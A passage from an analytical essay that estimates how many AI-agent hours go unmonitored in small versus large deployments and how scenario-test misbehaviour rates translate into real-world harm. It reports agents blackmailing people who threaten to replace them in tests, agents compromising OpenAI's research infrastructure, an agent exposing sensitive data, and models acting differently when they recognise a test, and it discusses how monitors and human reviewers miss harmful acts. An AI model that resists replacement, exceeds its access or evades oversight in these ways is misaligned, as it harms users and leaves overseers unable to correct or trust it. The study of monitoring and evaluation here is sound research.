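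An invented fleet of 100 deployments illustrates the arithmetic. Ten are thin and run 20 hours a day, with 80 percent of those hours unmonitored. The other 90 are thick and run two hours a day, with 5 percent unmonitored.

| | Thin | Thick | Thin share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Agent-hours per day | 200 | 180 | 53% |
| Unmonitored agent-hours per day | 160 | 9 | 95% |

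All three shares describe the same fleet. A company selling an escalation tool to operators might care most about the 10 percent, while someone who wants to know where a harmful act could go unopposed needs the 95 percent.

The result reverses if each thick deployment runs 100 agent-hours a day, which requires at least five agents working at once, and 10 percent of those hours are unmonitored. The thick deployments then produce 900 unmonitored hours a day, while the thin ones still produce 160. The thin share of unmonitored hours falls from 95 to 15 percent, although thin settings are still 10 percent of deployments and their monitoring has not changed.

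Most of this drop comes from the larger number of hours. With 100 agent-hours per thick deployment but the original 5 percent unmonitored, the thin share would be 26 percent. With the original two hours but 10 percent unmonitored, it would still be 90 percent. In this fleet, thin settings account for most unmonitored agent-hours only if the average thick deployment has fewer than about 1.8 of them a day. Large companies that run many agents in parallel could easily exceed that, even with good monitoring. The premise that thin settings dominate is therefore an empirical claim about fleet size and monitoring.

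The formula adds up individual deployments because using averages can give the wrong total. Suppose one agent works for one hour a day under constant supervision and another works for 19 hours with none. On average, they work ten hours and are unmonitored 50 percent of the time. Multiplying these averages by the number of agents gives ten unmonitored hours, but the true total is 19. If operators tend to leave their longest-running agents unmonitored, estimates based on averages will be too low.

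Circular reasoning is also a risk. Lack of review is one of the features that make a setting thin, so an analyst who classifies deployments by how much review they have will find, almost by definition, that thin settings account for most of the unmonitored hours. It is more informative to classify deployments by the agent's surroundings and measure the operator's monitoring separately.

### What counts as unmonitored

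An agent-hour is monitored only if someone or something can notice a harmful act and still has time to stop it. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent that starts its own overnight session once its user has been away for more than 30 minutes, and those hours may be unmonitored. The operator's policy for that session ruled out payments, external publication and destructive changes. These limits reduce the harm the agent can do, but they don't mean that anyone is watching, so they should inform the estimate of severity rather than the count of monitored hours.

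When every step is auto-approved while the user watches, the hour counts as monitored if the user can follow the work and stop the agent before it does damage. That is plausible for a long series of file edits, but much less so for an email that the agent sends as soon as it has written it. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved fewer actions individually but interrupted the agent more often, which suggests that many were still paying attention.

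The user also needs a way to intervene. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, found that some browser agents gave users no way to get involved during a task. Even if someone watches such an agent, the hour is unmonitored unless another safeguard is in place.

Manual approval can also be a formality. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that an agent then has more autonomy in practice than its settings suggest. An operator can test for this by inserting incorrect proposals, blocking them before they take effect, and checking whether reviewers notice. When a person is supposed to take over from an agent, the operator can also record how long this takes and what the agent does in the meantime.

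**If someone reads the logs a week later**, the hour is unmonitored for any act that does its damage within the week, such as a blackmail email. It could be monitored for a slower harm, such as false entries in accounts that the company will not use until the end of the quarter. *Recursive Governance* (2026) places daily log review at level 3 on a five-level scale of autonomy, above systems in which a person can intervene before an action takes effect. Even a day can be too long to wait, and Tech Policy Press' *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* mentions an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours before anyone caught it.

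Late review can reveal how often agents misbehave and help the operator undo some of the damage. But it shouldn't reduce the count of unmonitored hours unless the harm is slow enough for the reviewer to prevent it.

**Another model watches the agent.** The definition includes automated reviewers, so this hour can count as monitored even if everyone is asleep. The second model must be able to block the act or alert someone who can respond in time. If it only labels transcripts for people to read later, the hour is treated the same as in the weekly log review case.

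Coverage is easier to measure than effectiveness. IT Brief Australia reports that less than 0.1 percent of OpenAI's internal coding-agent traffic falls outside its monitoring system. That figure measures coverage, not how many harmful acts the system would catch or how quickly someone would respond. According to a reader's comment on *How we monitor internal coding agents*, an OpenAI researcher's post about the system, the monitor flagged everything employees had independently reported, as well as other behavior. That is encouraging, but this comparison cannot reveal acts that both the employees and the monitor missed.

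This case matters a lot for thin settings because a one-person firm can use an automated reviewer without hiring anyone. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that a session with no configured mode now starts in auto mode, in which a classifier can approve actions for the user. If such classifiers worked well enough to cut the unmonitored share of hours in the invented thin deployments to 5 percent, the same as in the thick ones, thin deployments' share of all unmonitored hours would fall from 95 to 53 percent, which is also their share of agent-hours.

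A yes-or-no label also doesn't distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones. An analyst could instead count part of each monitored hour as unmonitored, equal to the fraction of harmful acts the reviewer would miss. Suppose that reviewers in the original invented fleet miss one harmful act in five. The thin total rises from 160 to 168 unmonitored hours, and the thick total rises from 9 to about 43. The thin share falls to about 80 percent because most of the monitored hours are in thick organizations.

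### When hours are the wrong unit

One agent may do far more in an hour than another. Anthropic mentions a faster version of one of its models that generates output 2.5 times as quickly. If an agent's working speed rose by the same factor, its agent-hours for the same job would fall by 60 percent, although it would take the same actions and have the same opportunities to do harm. Jiang and Colditz measure an agent's working life in completed tasks for this reason.

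Parallel work causes a different error. If an agent divides a job among ten subagents that work simultaneously for an hour, the session lasts one hour but uses ten agent-hours. Session length therefore underestimates exposure in settings that use many subagents. Counting each subagent's time corrects this, but not differences in speed.

Aviation shows why time can be a poor guide to risk. In Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), landing takes up about 1 percent of a typical 1.5-hour flight but accounts for 35 percent of fatal accidents from 2016 to 2025, while cruising takes up 57 percent of the flight and accounts for 10 percent. Landing therefore has roughly 200 times as many fatal accidents per minute as cruising. Boeing reports accident rates per million departures, so an airline doesn't appear safer just because its flights spend longer at cruising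 altitude.

A similar adjustment for agents multiplies unmonitored hours by actions per hour. Suppose the thin agents in the original invented fleet mostly wait for email and take 30 actions an hour, while the thick agents write code and take 600. The thin agents then take 4,800 unmonitored actions a day and the thick agents 5,400. Thin settings have 95 percent of unmonitored hours but only 47 percent of unmonitored actions.

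Actions are the better unit when each step carries its own risk, such as deleting the wrong file. Even then, reading a document and transferring money shouldn't count equally, so an analyst might count only actions with lasting effects. Hours are better when the risk depends on events outside the agent's control. For example, the number of commands an agent runs doesn't affect when a message about a shutdown arrives, but an agent left alone for longer is more likely to receive one before anybody returns.

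## What usage data show about where agents run unwatched

Calculating the thin share of unmonitored hours requires three facts about each deployment: its agent-hours, the fraction of them that are unmonitored, and whether the agent's surroundings are thin. No published dataset contains all three, though several contain one, usually for users the researchers could easily reach.

### A million tool calls from unknown organizations

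Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, which thousands of customers use. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. For each call in the sample, Claude read the system prompt and the conversation so far, then judged whether a person was involved, what safeguards applied and whether the action was reversible. The researchers could not read customers' data because of privacy rules, so they checked Claude's judgments against internal data where they could.

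About 80 percent of the calls seemed to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73 percent of the calls. Only 0.8 percent of the actions looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

The other 27 percent of calls, which had no apparent human involvement, is a minimum for calls with no person visible in the conversation, not a measure of the unmonitored share. When the researchers checked Claude's labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right that no person was involved, but it sometimes saw a person where there was none. For instance, a conversation may contain a message from a human that the agent is only moderating or analyzing. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds.

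But the 27 percent figure could also overstate the unmonitored share, because Anthropic can't see oversight that happens outside the conversation. A customer's staff may approve the agent's work in a separate system before it takes effect, or the customer may run its own automated reviewer. The true share could therefore be higher or lower than 27 percent.

Irreversible actions give a slightly firmer limit. They made up 0.8 percent of the sample, or about 8,000 calls, but Anthropic doesn't report how many had no visible person. Irreversible calls with no visible person could therefore be anywhere from zero to 0.8 percent of the sample.

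None of these percentages can be converted to hours. One group of calls in the sample is automated health checks made during "heartbeats", the regular wake-ups of a system that runs continuously. An agent that wakes every half hour and makes one call each time makes 48 calls a day, while a coding agent that makes 600 calls an hour makes that many in about five minutes. An agent that runs around the clock therefore hardly appears in a sample of calls, although it may be the one that nobody is watching.

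The sample also lacks information about the organizations using the agents. Anthropic can tell its customers apart, since it drops groups of similar calls that involve too few of them, but it gives no breakdown by customer size. Even that breakdown would not show the size of the organizations where agents run, because a customer may be a software company whose product runs inside many other businesses. Dropping the small groups protects privacy but also hides unusual setups that only a few hobbyists use.

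Some of the calls may not come from real work. Anthropic suspects that many of the apparent data thefts in its sample were security evaluations. A researcher who runs a simulated company through the public API could therefore add to the usage data that others might later rely on to weight the results.

Anthropic's Economic Index, a separate series of usage reports, finds that automated use dominates the company's API traffic, while in just over half of Claude.ai chats people are learning, iterating on a task or getting feedback. These findings describe how people divide work with the model. A reviewer may still check an automated task before anything happens, so the findings neither contradict the 73 percent figure nor improve on it.

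### Claude Code, when somebody is at the keyboard

Anthropic can follow Claude Code through a whole session. About 20 percent of sessions ran with full auto-approval, in which Claude doesn't ask permission for individual steps, among users with fewer than 50 sessions, compared with over 40 percent among users with 750 sessions. Interruptions also became more common with experience. Users interrupted 5 percent of turns (the stretches of work between Claude starting and stopping) when they were newer and about 9 percent when they were more experienced.

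The share of sessions that are auto-approved could be quite different from the share of time they take up. If auto-approved sessions make up 40 percent of sessions and last three times as long as the others, they account for 67 percent of the hours. Users may still be monitoring the work during some of those hours.

Interruptions are better evidence that a user was present. If experienced users interrupt 9 percent of turns, someone was paying attention at some point in at least that many. We can infer much less from an uninterrupted turn, since the user may have read every line or been away. In 32 percent of interruptions, users wanted to correct Claude or supply missing technical context, and in 17 percent Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The common reasons Anthropic lists do not include stopping a harmful act.

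Claude also stops on its own, and it asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it. About 11 percent of these stops are requests for approval or confirmation. They let a person step in only when the agent decides to ask, so they offer little protection against an agent that has decided to do something its user would forbid.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. At the peak in early January 2026, one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. The longest turns then became somewhat shorter, possibly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February and the new users worked differently with the tool. A user is more likely to leave during a 45-minute turn than during a 45-second one, but we can't calculate from these two figures how much of Claude's total working time falls in long turns.

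The oversight figures are also somewhat dated, because Anthropic collected them before Claude Code's default changed from manual approval to the classifier-based auto mode. Since then, the share of sessions without manual approval has probably risen, while the share with no reviewer of any kind may have fallen.

The closest thing to a later edition is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, published in June 2026. It measures who makes the decisions in about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, but it doesn't update the rates of auto-approval or human involvement. Users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do and 20 percent of those about how to do it. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt set off about ten actions on average, sometimes more than 100. So most users choose the goal and leave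 the individual commands, including any risky ones, to Claude.

Both studies of Claude Code cover only interactive sessions, in which a person exchanges prompts with the agent. The June report leaves out non-interactive use, such as jobs that a script starts, and describes it as "a substantial share of activity". Anthropic calls finding a way to measure it a priority for future work. This is a serious gap for estimating unmonitored hours, because an agent that a script starts at midnight is much more likely to run unwatched than one answering a person's prompts.

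### Surveys of builders and companies

Surveys can cover the organization and its procedures, which usage logs mostly leave out. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents. Its main survey results cover the 86 systems that were in production or pilot use. In 68 percent of these systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47 percent it took fewer than five. People checked whether outputs were correct in 74 percent of the systems.

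Of the respondents, only 60 answered the question about the number of steps and only 31 answered the one about checks. Even if the sample were random, the 95 percent intervals would be wide, at about 56 to 79 percent and 57 to 86 percent. It was not random, because the researchers found respondents through a summit, an online course, a meetup and social networks, and began their interviews with contacts at major technology companies. They present the results as qualitative evidence about how teams work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

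The survey also counts each system once, however much it runs. Suppose the 68 percent take five steps at a time, the other 32 percent take 100, and all run equally often. The smaller group then takes 90 percent of the steps. So even if most surveyed agents are closely supervised, most agent activity may not be.

People can sometimes still intervene when an agent runs for a long time. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had agents that could work without anyone waiting for a reply, and some processed requests in hourly or overnight batches. But in some teams the agent only recommended a change, which an engineer then approved and carried out. Such an agent can work unattended all night without being able to change anything important before morning. To classify those hours, a survey would have to record both how long the agent runs and when its actions take effect.

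*The 2025 AI Agent Index* uses a different sampling frame. It covers 30 widely used agent products in detail and deliberately leaves out many newer and smaller ones. This is useful for finding out which products let users step in. But the same product may run in a bank and on a hobbyist's laptop, so the index can't show how common either setting is.

The best recent figures by company size come from consultancies, which sell advice on AI and benefit when companies worry about falling behind. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Among respondents from organizations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40 percent said their organization was scaling AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among those from smaller organizations, the figure was 22 percent, about the same as the year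 before. The respondents came from 97 nations, according to IDM's article on the survey, *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*.

The survey counts respondents, not agents, so it doesn't show whether large companies run most agents. If they do, the thick side of the comparison may have far more agent-hours than the number of deployments suggests. The two percentages correspond to about 238 respondents from large organizations and 228 from smaller ones, but small businesses vastly outnumber large ones in the economy as a whole. Most organizations with agents are therefore probably smaller ones, though either group could account for most agent-hours.

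The dividing line is also too high for this purpose. A company with revenue of $900 million may have thousands of employees and a legal department, but the published breakdown puts it in the same "smaller" category as a founder working alone.

Large companies with many rules for their employees may not have equally good controls on their AI agents. In a Deloitte survey, 74 percent of companies said they plan to deploy agentic AI within two years, but only 21 percent said they have a mature model for governing autonomous agents. The companies judged their own maturity, and a low figure helps Deloitte sell governance advice.

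### How closely people watch

Interviews give some idea of the many things "human involvement" can mean in practice. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the authors also worked. The developers set rules and limits before a task, planned it together with the agent, watched it work, and reviewed the result.

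Of these practices, only watching in real time clearly makes an hour count as monitored. A review counts only if it happens before the result takes effect, which is often possible for code waiting for release but not for a command that has already deleted a folder.

The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee of correct code, which saves time but misses any problem the tests don't cover. The researchers chose heavy users in well-resourced organizations and expected less experienced people to have more trouble. We can't tell from their study how common each practice is, but it suggests that oversight is incomplete even where the conditions for it are good.

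Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that human oversight of agents gets worse with use. Agents produce plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and people who must approve one request after another stop paying attention. The better an automated system works, the less practice its overseer gets, so the overseer may be least prepared to step in when it finally fails. Long experience with other kinds of automation supports this. However, their position paper does not estimate how many harmful acts overseers of AI agents miss. It also shares an author with the interview study and cites its findings, so the two are not independent evidence.

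If this argument is right, the 73 percent from Anthropic's API and the 74 percent from the survey of builders both overstate effective monitoring. Correcting these figures would probably add more unmonitored hours to thick settings than to thin ones, as in the invented fleet.

### The laboratories' own fleets

The published figures closest to a count of agent-hours come from AI companies and cover only their own staff. In August 2026, the internal platform that Anthropic uses most had about 30,000 agents running at once on research and engineering tasks, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Soni reports the same number in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story based on the same company post. If 30,000 is an average over day and night, agents on the platform ran for about 720,000 agent-hours a day, or 22 million in the month.

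An automated monitor checks every action before the agent can carry it out, usually within seconds. It analyzed more than a billion decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, which is at least 21,000 blocks, or roughly 700 a day. Another system examines the agents' activity afterwards, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and sends about 50 of the most serious cases to people.

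All of these hours are monitored if automated reviewers count as monitors, but almost none may be if only people count, apart from the hours that employees watch in the course of their work. The choice of definition greatly affects any comparison with thin settings. In the invented fleet, each thin deployment had 16 unmonitored hours a day. It would take 45,000 such deployments to match the unmonitored hours on Anthropic's platform if its automated monitor were ignored. If the monitor missed 5 percent of harmful acts, and the analyst therefore counted 5 percent of the hours as unmonitored, it would take 2,250.

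Nobody outside Anthropic can say which figure is closer. A very low block rate could mean either that the agents almost never try anything harmful or that the monitor is bad at recognizing it. Anthropic could find out which by testing the monitor with planted actions, as operators can test human reviewers.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, its agents had run for less total time than its staff worked. These figures cover most, but not all, of the organization's agent use. If a workday is eight hours, the ratio equals nearly 25 agent-hours per human workday. Even if researchers did nothing but watch agents, one at a time, they could watch only about a third of those hours.

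Over the previous six months, researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A large minority of these tasks succeeded without any intervention, and a single correction in the middle of a task doesn't show that anyone was watching the rest of it. According to Anthropic's autonomy study, the average number of interventions in the company's internal Claude Code sessions fell from 5.4 in August 2025 to 3.3 in December.

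These organizations must therefore rely on automated monitoring for most of their agents' working time. OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents covers all but a tiny fraction of their traffic, but coverage can differ within one company. OpenAI extended its monitoring after discovering in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The laboratories also differ from most operators because they have security teams that specialize in AI and cheap access to their own models. A bank or a retailer with many agents may therefore have far fewer agent hours and much weaker monitoring.

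### What is known, what can be bounded and what is missing

The largest gap in the usage data concerns agents that no provider can observe. Developers of open-weight models let others download the models and run them on their own computers, so a developer may receive no record of what its model does. In the interviews by Pan and colleagues, 17 of 20 teams used closed models and the other three used open ones. But one reason for choosing an open model was having so much work that a provider's fees would have been prohibitive, so agents built on open models could account for a larger share of hours than of deployments. A hospital or a bank may also choose an open model to keep its data private, so these unseen hours are not all in thin settings.

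Hobbyists' persistent agents are almost as hard to count. Some use commercial models, and their calls may appear in Anthropic's sample, but the sample doesn't distinguish hobbyists' agents from companies' agents. Others run on open-weight models at home. Surveys of companies and professional developers miss most of these hobbyists.

| Quantity | Status | Evidence and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-approval in interactive Claude Code sessions | Known up to early 2026 | About 20% of new users' sessions and over 40% of experienced users'; share of hours unknown |
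| Size of laboratories' internal fleets | Known for parts of two companies | About 30,000 agents at once on one Anthropic platform; 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in OpenAI's research organization |
| Scaling of agents by company size | Known from a consultancy's survey | 40% of large and 22% of smaller organizations; no agent-hours |
| API calls with no visible person | Bounded for Anthropic | At least 27%; review outside the conversation is invisible |
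| Irreversible API calls with no visible person | Bounded for Anthropic | Between 0 and 0.8% of calls |
| Non-interactive Claude Code use | Missing | A "substantial share" of activity, with no figure |
| Harmful acts that reviewers miss | Missing | Counts of blocked actions, but no published miss rate for the internal fleets |
| Agents on open-weight models | Missing | 3 of 20 interviewed teams; no count of agents or hours |
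| Hobbyists' persistent agents | Missing | No count of owners, agents or hours |
| Thin share of unmonitored hours | Missing | No useful upper or lower bound |

The data do not settle whether thin settings account for most unmonitored hours. In favor of the claim, the laboratories with the largest known fleets automatically check nearly all of their agents' actions, and the usage Anthropic has not yet measured includes unattended jobs of a kind that a one-person firm can easily start. Against it, large organizations are adopting agents faster, a single company can run tens of thousands at once, and even a modest failure rate among its reviewers would add many unmonitored hours in thick settings. Small operators can also use automated reviewers, which would reduce the unmonitored hours in thin settings.

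Model providers could narrow the range considerably by publishing, for each customer size, the running time of non-interactive sessions and how much of that time a reviewer could block an action. These figures would not cover open-weight models, for which researchers would have to survey operators or obtain their logs. Until such data exist, an analyst who needs a thin share has to assume one and show how much the result changes with that assumption.

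## From a scenario's rate to an estimate for the real mix of settings

A complete record of where agents work would not be enough to turn a scenario's misbehavior rate into an estimate of harm. An agent that blackmails anyone who threatens to replace it does no harm if nobody makes the threat, or if a reviewer stops every message it sends. Estimating the harm therefore also requires knowing how often people make such threats, how likely someone is to catch the blackmail, and how much damage it does when nobody catches it.

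### The five terms

The estimate is a sum over kinds of settings. For each setting s, an analyst multiplies five terms and then adds up the products:

expected harm per agent-hour = sum over s of (wₛ × rₛ × pₛ × mₛ × dₛ)

| Symbol | Term | Meaning | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | Exposure weight | Share of all agent-hours in this setting | Usage data |
| r | Provocation rate | Provocations per agent-hour | Operators' logs and surveys |
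| p | Act probability | Chance that the agent does the harmful act after one provocation | Scenario tests |
| m | Miss probability | Chance that nobody catches the act in time | Planted acts that test the reviewers |
| d | Severity | Average harm of an act that nobody catches | Past losses |

Suppose an operator has only one kind of setting, so its weight is 1. A provocation occurs once in 1,000 agent-hours, the agent responds harmfully 40 percent of the time, 80 percent of those harmful acts go uncaught, and each uncaught act costs $10,000. The expected harm is then $3.20 per agent-hour. If provocations occur once in 100,000 agent-hours instead, the expected harm is about three cents per agent-hour, although a scenario test would give the same 40 percent in both cases.

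Several recent frameworks use shorter versions of this product. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, multiplies the probability of a failure by the probability that it causes harm despite the deployment's controls and by the severity of that harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, multiplies severity, probability and usage. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) covers deliberate misuse and multiplies the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success. The five-term version splits the probability of failure into separate terms for the provocation and the agent's response, because a scenario test supplies the provocation.

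The formula leaves out harm that needs no provocation, such as Claude Opus 4.6 shutting down all of a user's processes during ordinary work. An analyst can add a separate rate for such accidents but can't get it from a blackmail test. Multiplying the terms also doesn't make the result a reliable forecast. *R-BED* says its own formula is not a validated model of losses, and the same caution applies to the longer formula here.

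Analysts can easily count monitoring twice. The miss probability has to account for monitoring if the weights are shares of all agent-hours. But shares of unmonitored agent-hours already account for it, so with those weights the miss probability should be 1. The result is then harm per unmonitored agent-hour, which isn't directly comparable to harm per agent-hour.

### What a scenario test measures

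A scenario test measures the act probability in one constructed version of one setting. The testers write the provocation into every run, so the results don't show how often real agents meet one. Most simulations record only attempts, so they don't measure the miss probability or the severity either.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* distinguishes two kinds of test that insurers might use. Red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, shows how badly it fails under a given amount of pressure. Performance evaluations measure how often it fails in expected conditions. The Summit Bridge experiments used deliberately tuned prompts, so they are red teaming. An insurer who used their blackmail rate as a performance figure would charge every customer for a situation that few of them may ever face.

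The act probability is also hard to isolate, because an agent may overlook the provocation. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports experiments that planted cues in agents' surroundings and recorded whether each agent read them. For one type of hazard, "authority", agents read the cue in 74.2 percent of about 33,000 runs. The failure occurred in 47.6 percent of the runs where the agent had read the cue and 7.1 percent of those where it had not.

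This can reverse a comparison between models. Across all runs with the authority cue, GPT-5.6 terra failed more often than Qwen3 235B, at 41 percent against 34 percent. But terra read the cue in 95 percent of its runs, and Qwen in only 55 percent. Among the runs where the model read the cue, terra failed in 43 percent and Qwen in 56 percent. These figures are closer to the act probability. The chance that a model reads the cue belongs in the provocation rate, and it may be quite different in a real inbox.

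Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young contrast a typical questionnaire item, which states outright that the model will be retired tomorrow, with a sketch of what an office agent might receive. In the sketch, the same news appears in a cheerful email about a software update, among chat messages about lunch and a fire-safety policy. An agent that never connects the email with its own future has not been provoked in any useful sense. A test that states the threat outright does not check whether the agent would make that connection.

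The act probability can also vary widely among scenarios that an analyst might group together. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) covers 40 scenarios, with up to 24 combinations of model and instructions in each. The share of combinations with serious violations was zero in a scenario about a mental-health chatbot and 83.3 percent in one about an education assistant. The average of the two is about 42 percent if they are weighted equally, but about 8 percent if they are weighted by deployment and companies run nine mental-health chatbots for every education assistant.

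For this reason, *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* recommends weighting the scenarios in HELM, a broad suite of language-model tests, by how often each one occurs in deployment and how much is at stake. It recommends reporting the result of a test made up of trick questions separately, and combining it with the main score only when someone has estimated how common such questions are. A blackmail scenario is more like the trick questions than like an agent's typical work.

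### The invented fleet, with behavior added

The invented fleet from earlier had ten thin deployments, which ran a combined 160 unmonitored hours a day, and 90 thick ones, which ran a combined nine. Suppose the agents respond to a provocation with a harmful act 40 percent of the time in thin settings and 2 percent of the time in thick ones. The average rate for the fleet then depends on the unit used to weight the two settings, such as deployments or unmonitored hours.

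| Weights based on | Thin share | Average act probability |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 10% | 5.8% |
| Agent-hours | 53% | 22% |
| Unmonitored agent-hours | 95% | 38% |

All three averages are correct. An experimenter who picked a deployment at random and provoked its agent once would see a harmful act 5.8 percent of the time. The figure would be 22 percent for a random hour of agent work and 38 percent for a random unmonitored hour. Someone could therefore use this table to report a reassuring or an alarming figure by choosing which average to cite, without changing any of the data.

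These averages assume that provocations are equally common everywhere, and they don't measure how many harmful acts to expect. Suppose one provocation occurs per 1,000 agent-hours in both kinds of setting. The fleet then produces about 23 unmonitored harmful acts a year, nearly all of them in thin settings. If provocations are instead one-tenth as common in thin settings, the number falls to about 2.4 a year, but the average act probability, weighted by where unmonitored provocations occur, falls only from 38 to 26 percent.

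Thin settings may produce fewer provocations, because most of the tested provocations come from people, such as an executive who plans to replace the agent or a manager whose new strategy conflicts with its goal. An agent that tidies one person's files overnight has fewer people around to create such conflicts. But vague instructions can also provoke misbehavior, and a person working alone may have nobody to point out that an instruction is vague. Nobody has published a provocation rate for either kind of setting, so the example's tenfold difference and the equal rate are both assumptions.

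### Two conditions for carrying a rate across

Medical researchers face a similar problem when the people in a trial differ from the patients who will receive the treatment. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine a trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older on average. If the effect depends on age, the researcher can weight the effect in each age group by that group's share of New York's population:

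effect in New York = sum over age groups of (effect in Los Angeles at that age × New York's share at that age)

Demographers have used this method, called standardization, for about a century. Survey researchers use a similar method, called post-stratification, to weight groups of respondents to match the population. In *Generalizing Evidence From Randomized Clinical Trials to Target Populations*, Cole and Stuart (2010) standardized the results of an HIV treatment trial with 1,156 participants to a specified target population. They used inverse-probability weighting, which gives more weight to participants if people like them were unlikely to enter the trial.

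The same arithmetic works for tests of agents. Suppose half the runs in a test suite take place in thin settings, but only 10 percent of real exposure does. Each thin run gets a weight of 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, and each thick run gets 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. With only two groups, this gives the same answer as averaging the runs within each group and weighting the averages by 10 and 90 percent.

Both methods need the tests to cover every kind of setting that has weight in the real mix, a condition statisticians call positivity. *A Critical Review of Methods for Real-World Applications* (2022) illustrates it with body mass index (BMI): researchers can't apply results from people with a BMI above 35 to people who are only at risk of obesity, because nobody in the second group has a BMI that high. If the tests leave out a kind of setting, no choice of weights can make up for it, because there are no results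 from that setting to weight.

The methods also require that, within a group of settings defined by the same features, agents behave the same way in tests as in the real world. If the groups are simply "thin" and "thick", an agent in a thin test must misbehave as often as one that meets the same provocation in a thin workplace.

If analysts have data on the features of both the tests and real deployments, they can partly check coverage by comparing them. The condition on behavior is harder to check. *Global sensitivity analysis for studies extending inferences from a randomized trial* (2022) calls the medical equivalent "often a strong and untestable assumption", which researchers must judge from what they know of the subject. Pearl and Bareinboim observe that researchers would rather list threats to their conclusions than state the assumptions that would justify them, since listing threats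 looks prudent and stating assumptions invites criticism. The caveats in the 2025 blackmail study are mostly threats of this kind. The study cautions against generalizing but doesn't state what would have to be true for a blackmail rate to apply elsewhere.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) states a related requirement for AI. Testers may sample tasks in different proportions from deployment, and may change those proportions as results come in, but the ratio between the deployment and test proportions must be known and bounded. Testers need to know the ratio to calculate the weights. It must be bounded because if a kind of task were common in deployment but almost absent from the tests, a few runs would carry a very large weight.

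### How thin scenarios fail both conditions

The blackmail scenario covers little of what people do with agents in thin settings. Many real unmonitored hours probably come from overnight coding loops, scheduled jobs and hobbyists' persistent agents, but the blackmail tests didn't cover any of these. Their hundreds of runs come from a setting that may have very little weight in the real mix.

A larger random sample would fill some gaps in coverage but not all. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) considers a kind of prompt so rare that a test set of a million prompts would probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred. A large enough sample would include some of these prompts, but other settings can never appear in a test. For medical trials, *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations*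 (2026) notes that such gaps require extra assumptions or a narrower target population.

Evaluation awareness creates a gap of this kind. If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, then being in a real workplace affects its behavior, and no simulated run has that feature. Suppressing the model's internal signs of awareness may bring the test closer to the real case, but an analyst who relies on this must also assume that the model then behaves as it would in a real workplace.

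The condition on behavior fails because small details of a scenario can matter more than the organization around the agent. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a task with a safe tool and a harmful one. The safe tool kept returning errors while messages put the agent under pressure, for example from a deadline or a lack of resources. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8 percent on the benchmark's measure of how often a model chooses the harmful tool. The score rose to 59.3 percent when the harmful tools were given innocent names, although the tools did the same things and carried the same warnings.

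No definition of a thin organization includes the names of its tools. Suppose the tests of thin settings use dangerous-sounding tool names, while real thin settings mostly use bland ones. An analyst who weights the test results by organization type would then use a rate for thin settings that is far too low for o4-mini. Adding tool names to the definition would correct this error, but nostalgebraist's rewrites of the blackmail scenario showed that a single instruction in the prompt can matter just as much. Each added feature also splits the tests into smaller groups, which makes coverage worse.

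Thinness may also be only a proxy for whatever actually changes the misbehavior rate. In a second example from Pearl and Bareinboim, the researcher knows people's language skills in Los Angeles and New York but not their ages. Skills don't influence the treatment's effect, but they are related to age, which does. If New Yorkers have better skills because they are older, the researcher should adjust for the difference. But if they are no older and learn earlier, the Los Angeles result already applies, and adjusting it would introduce an error. The researcher can't tell which is true from the skills data alone.

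Inbox length is a similar stand-in. A real one-person firm may have few emails because it has few customers and colleagues, but a simulated company has few because the testers wrote only what the plot needed. Its short inbox therefore also comes with obvious leverage for the agent and no other way out of its situation. If those features cause the blackmail, weighting the blackmail rate by the share of real firms with short inboxes would give the wrong answer, even with an accurate count of the firms.

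### What driving-safety engineers measure

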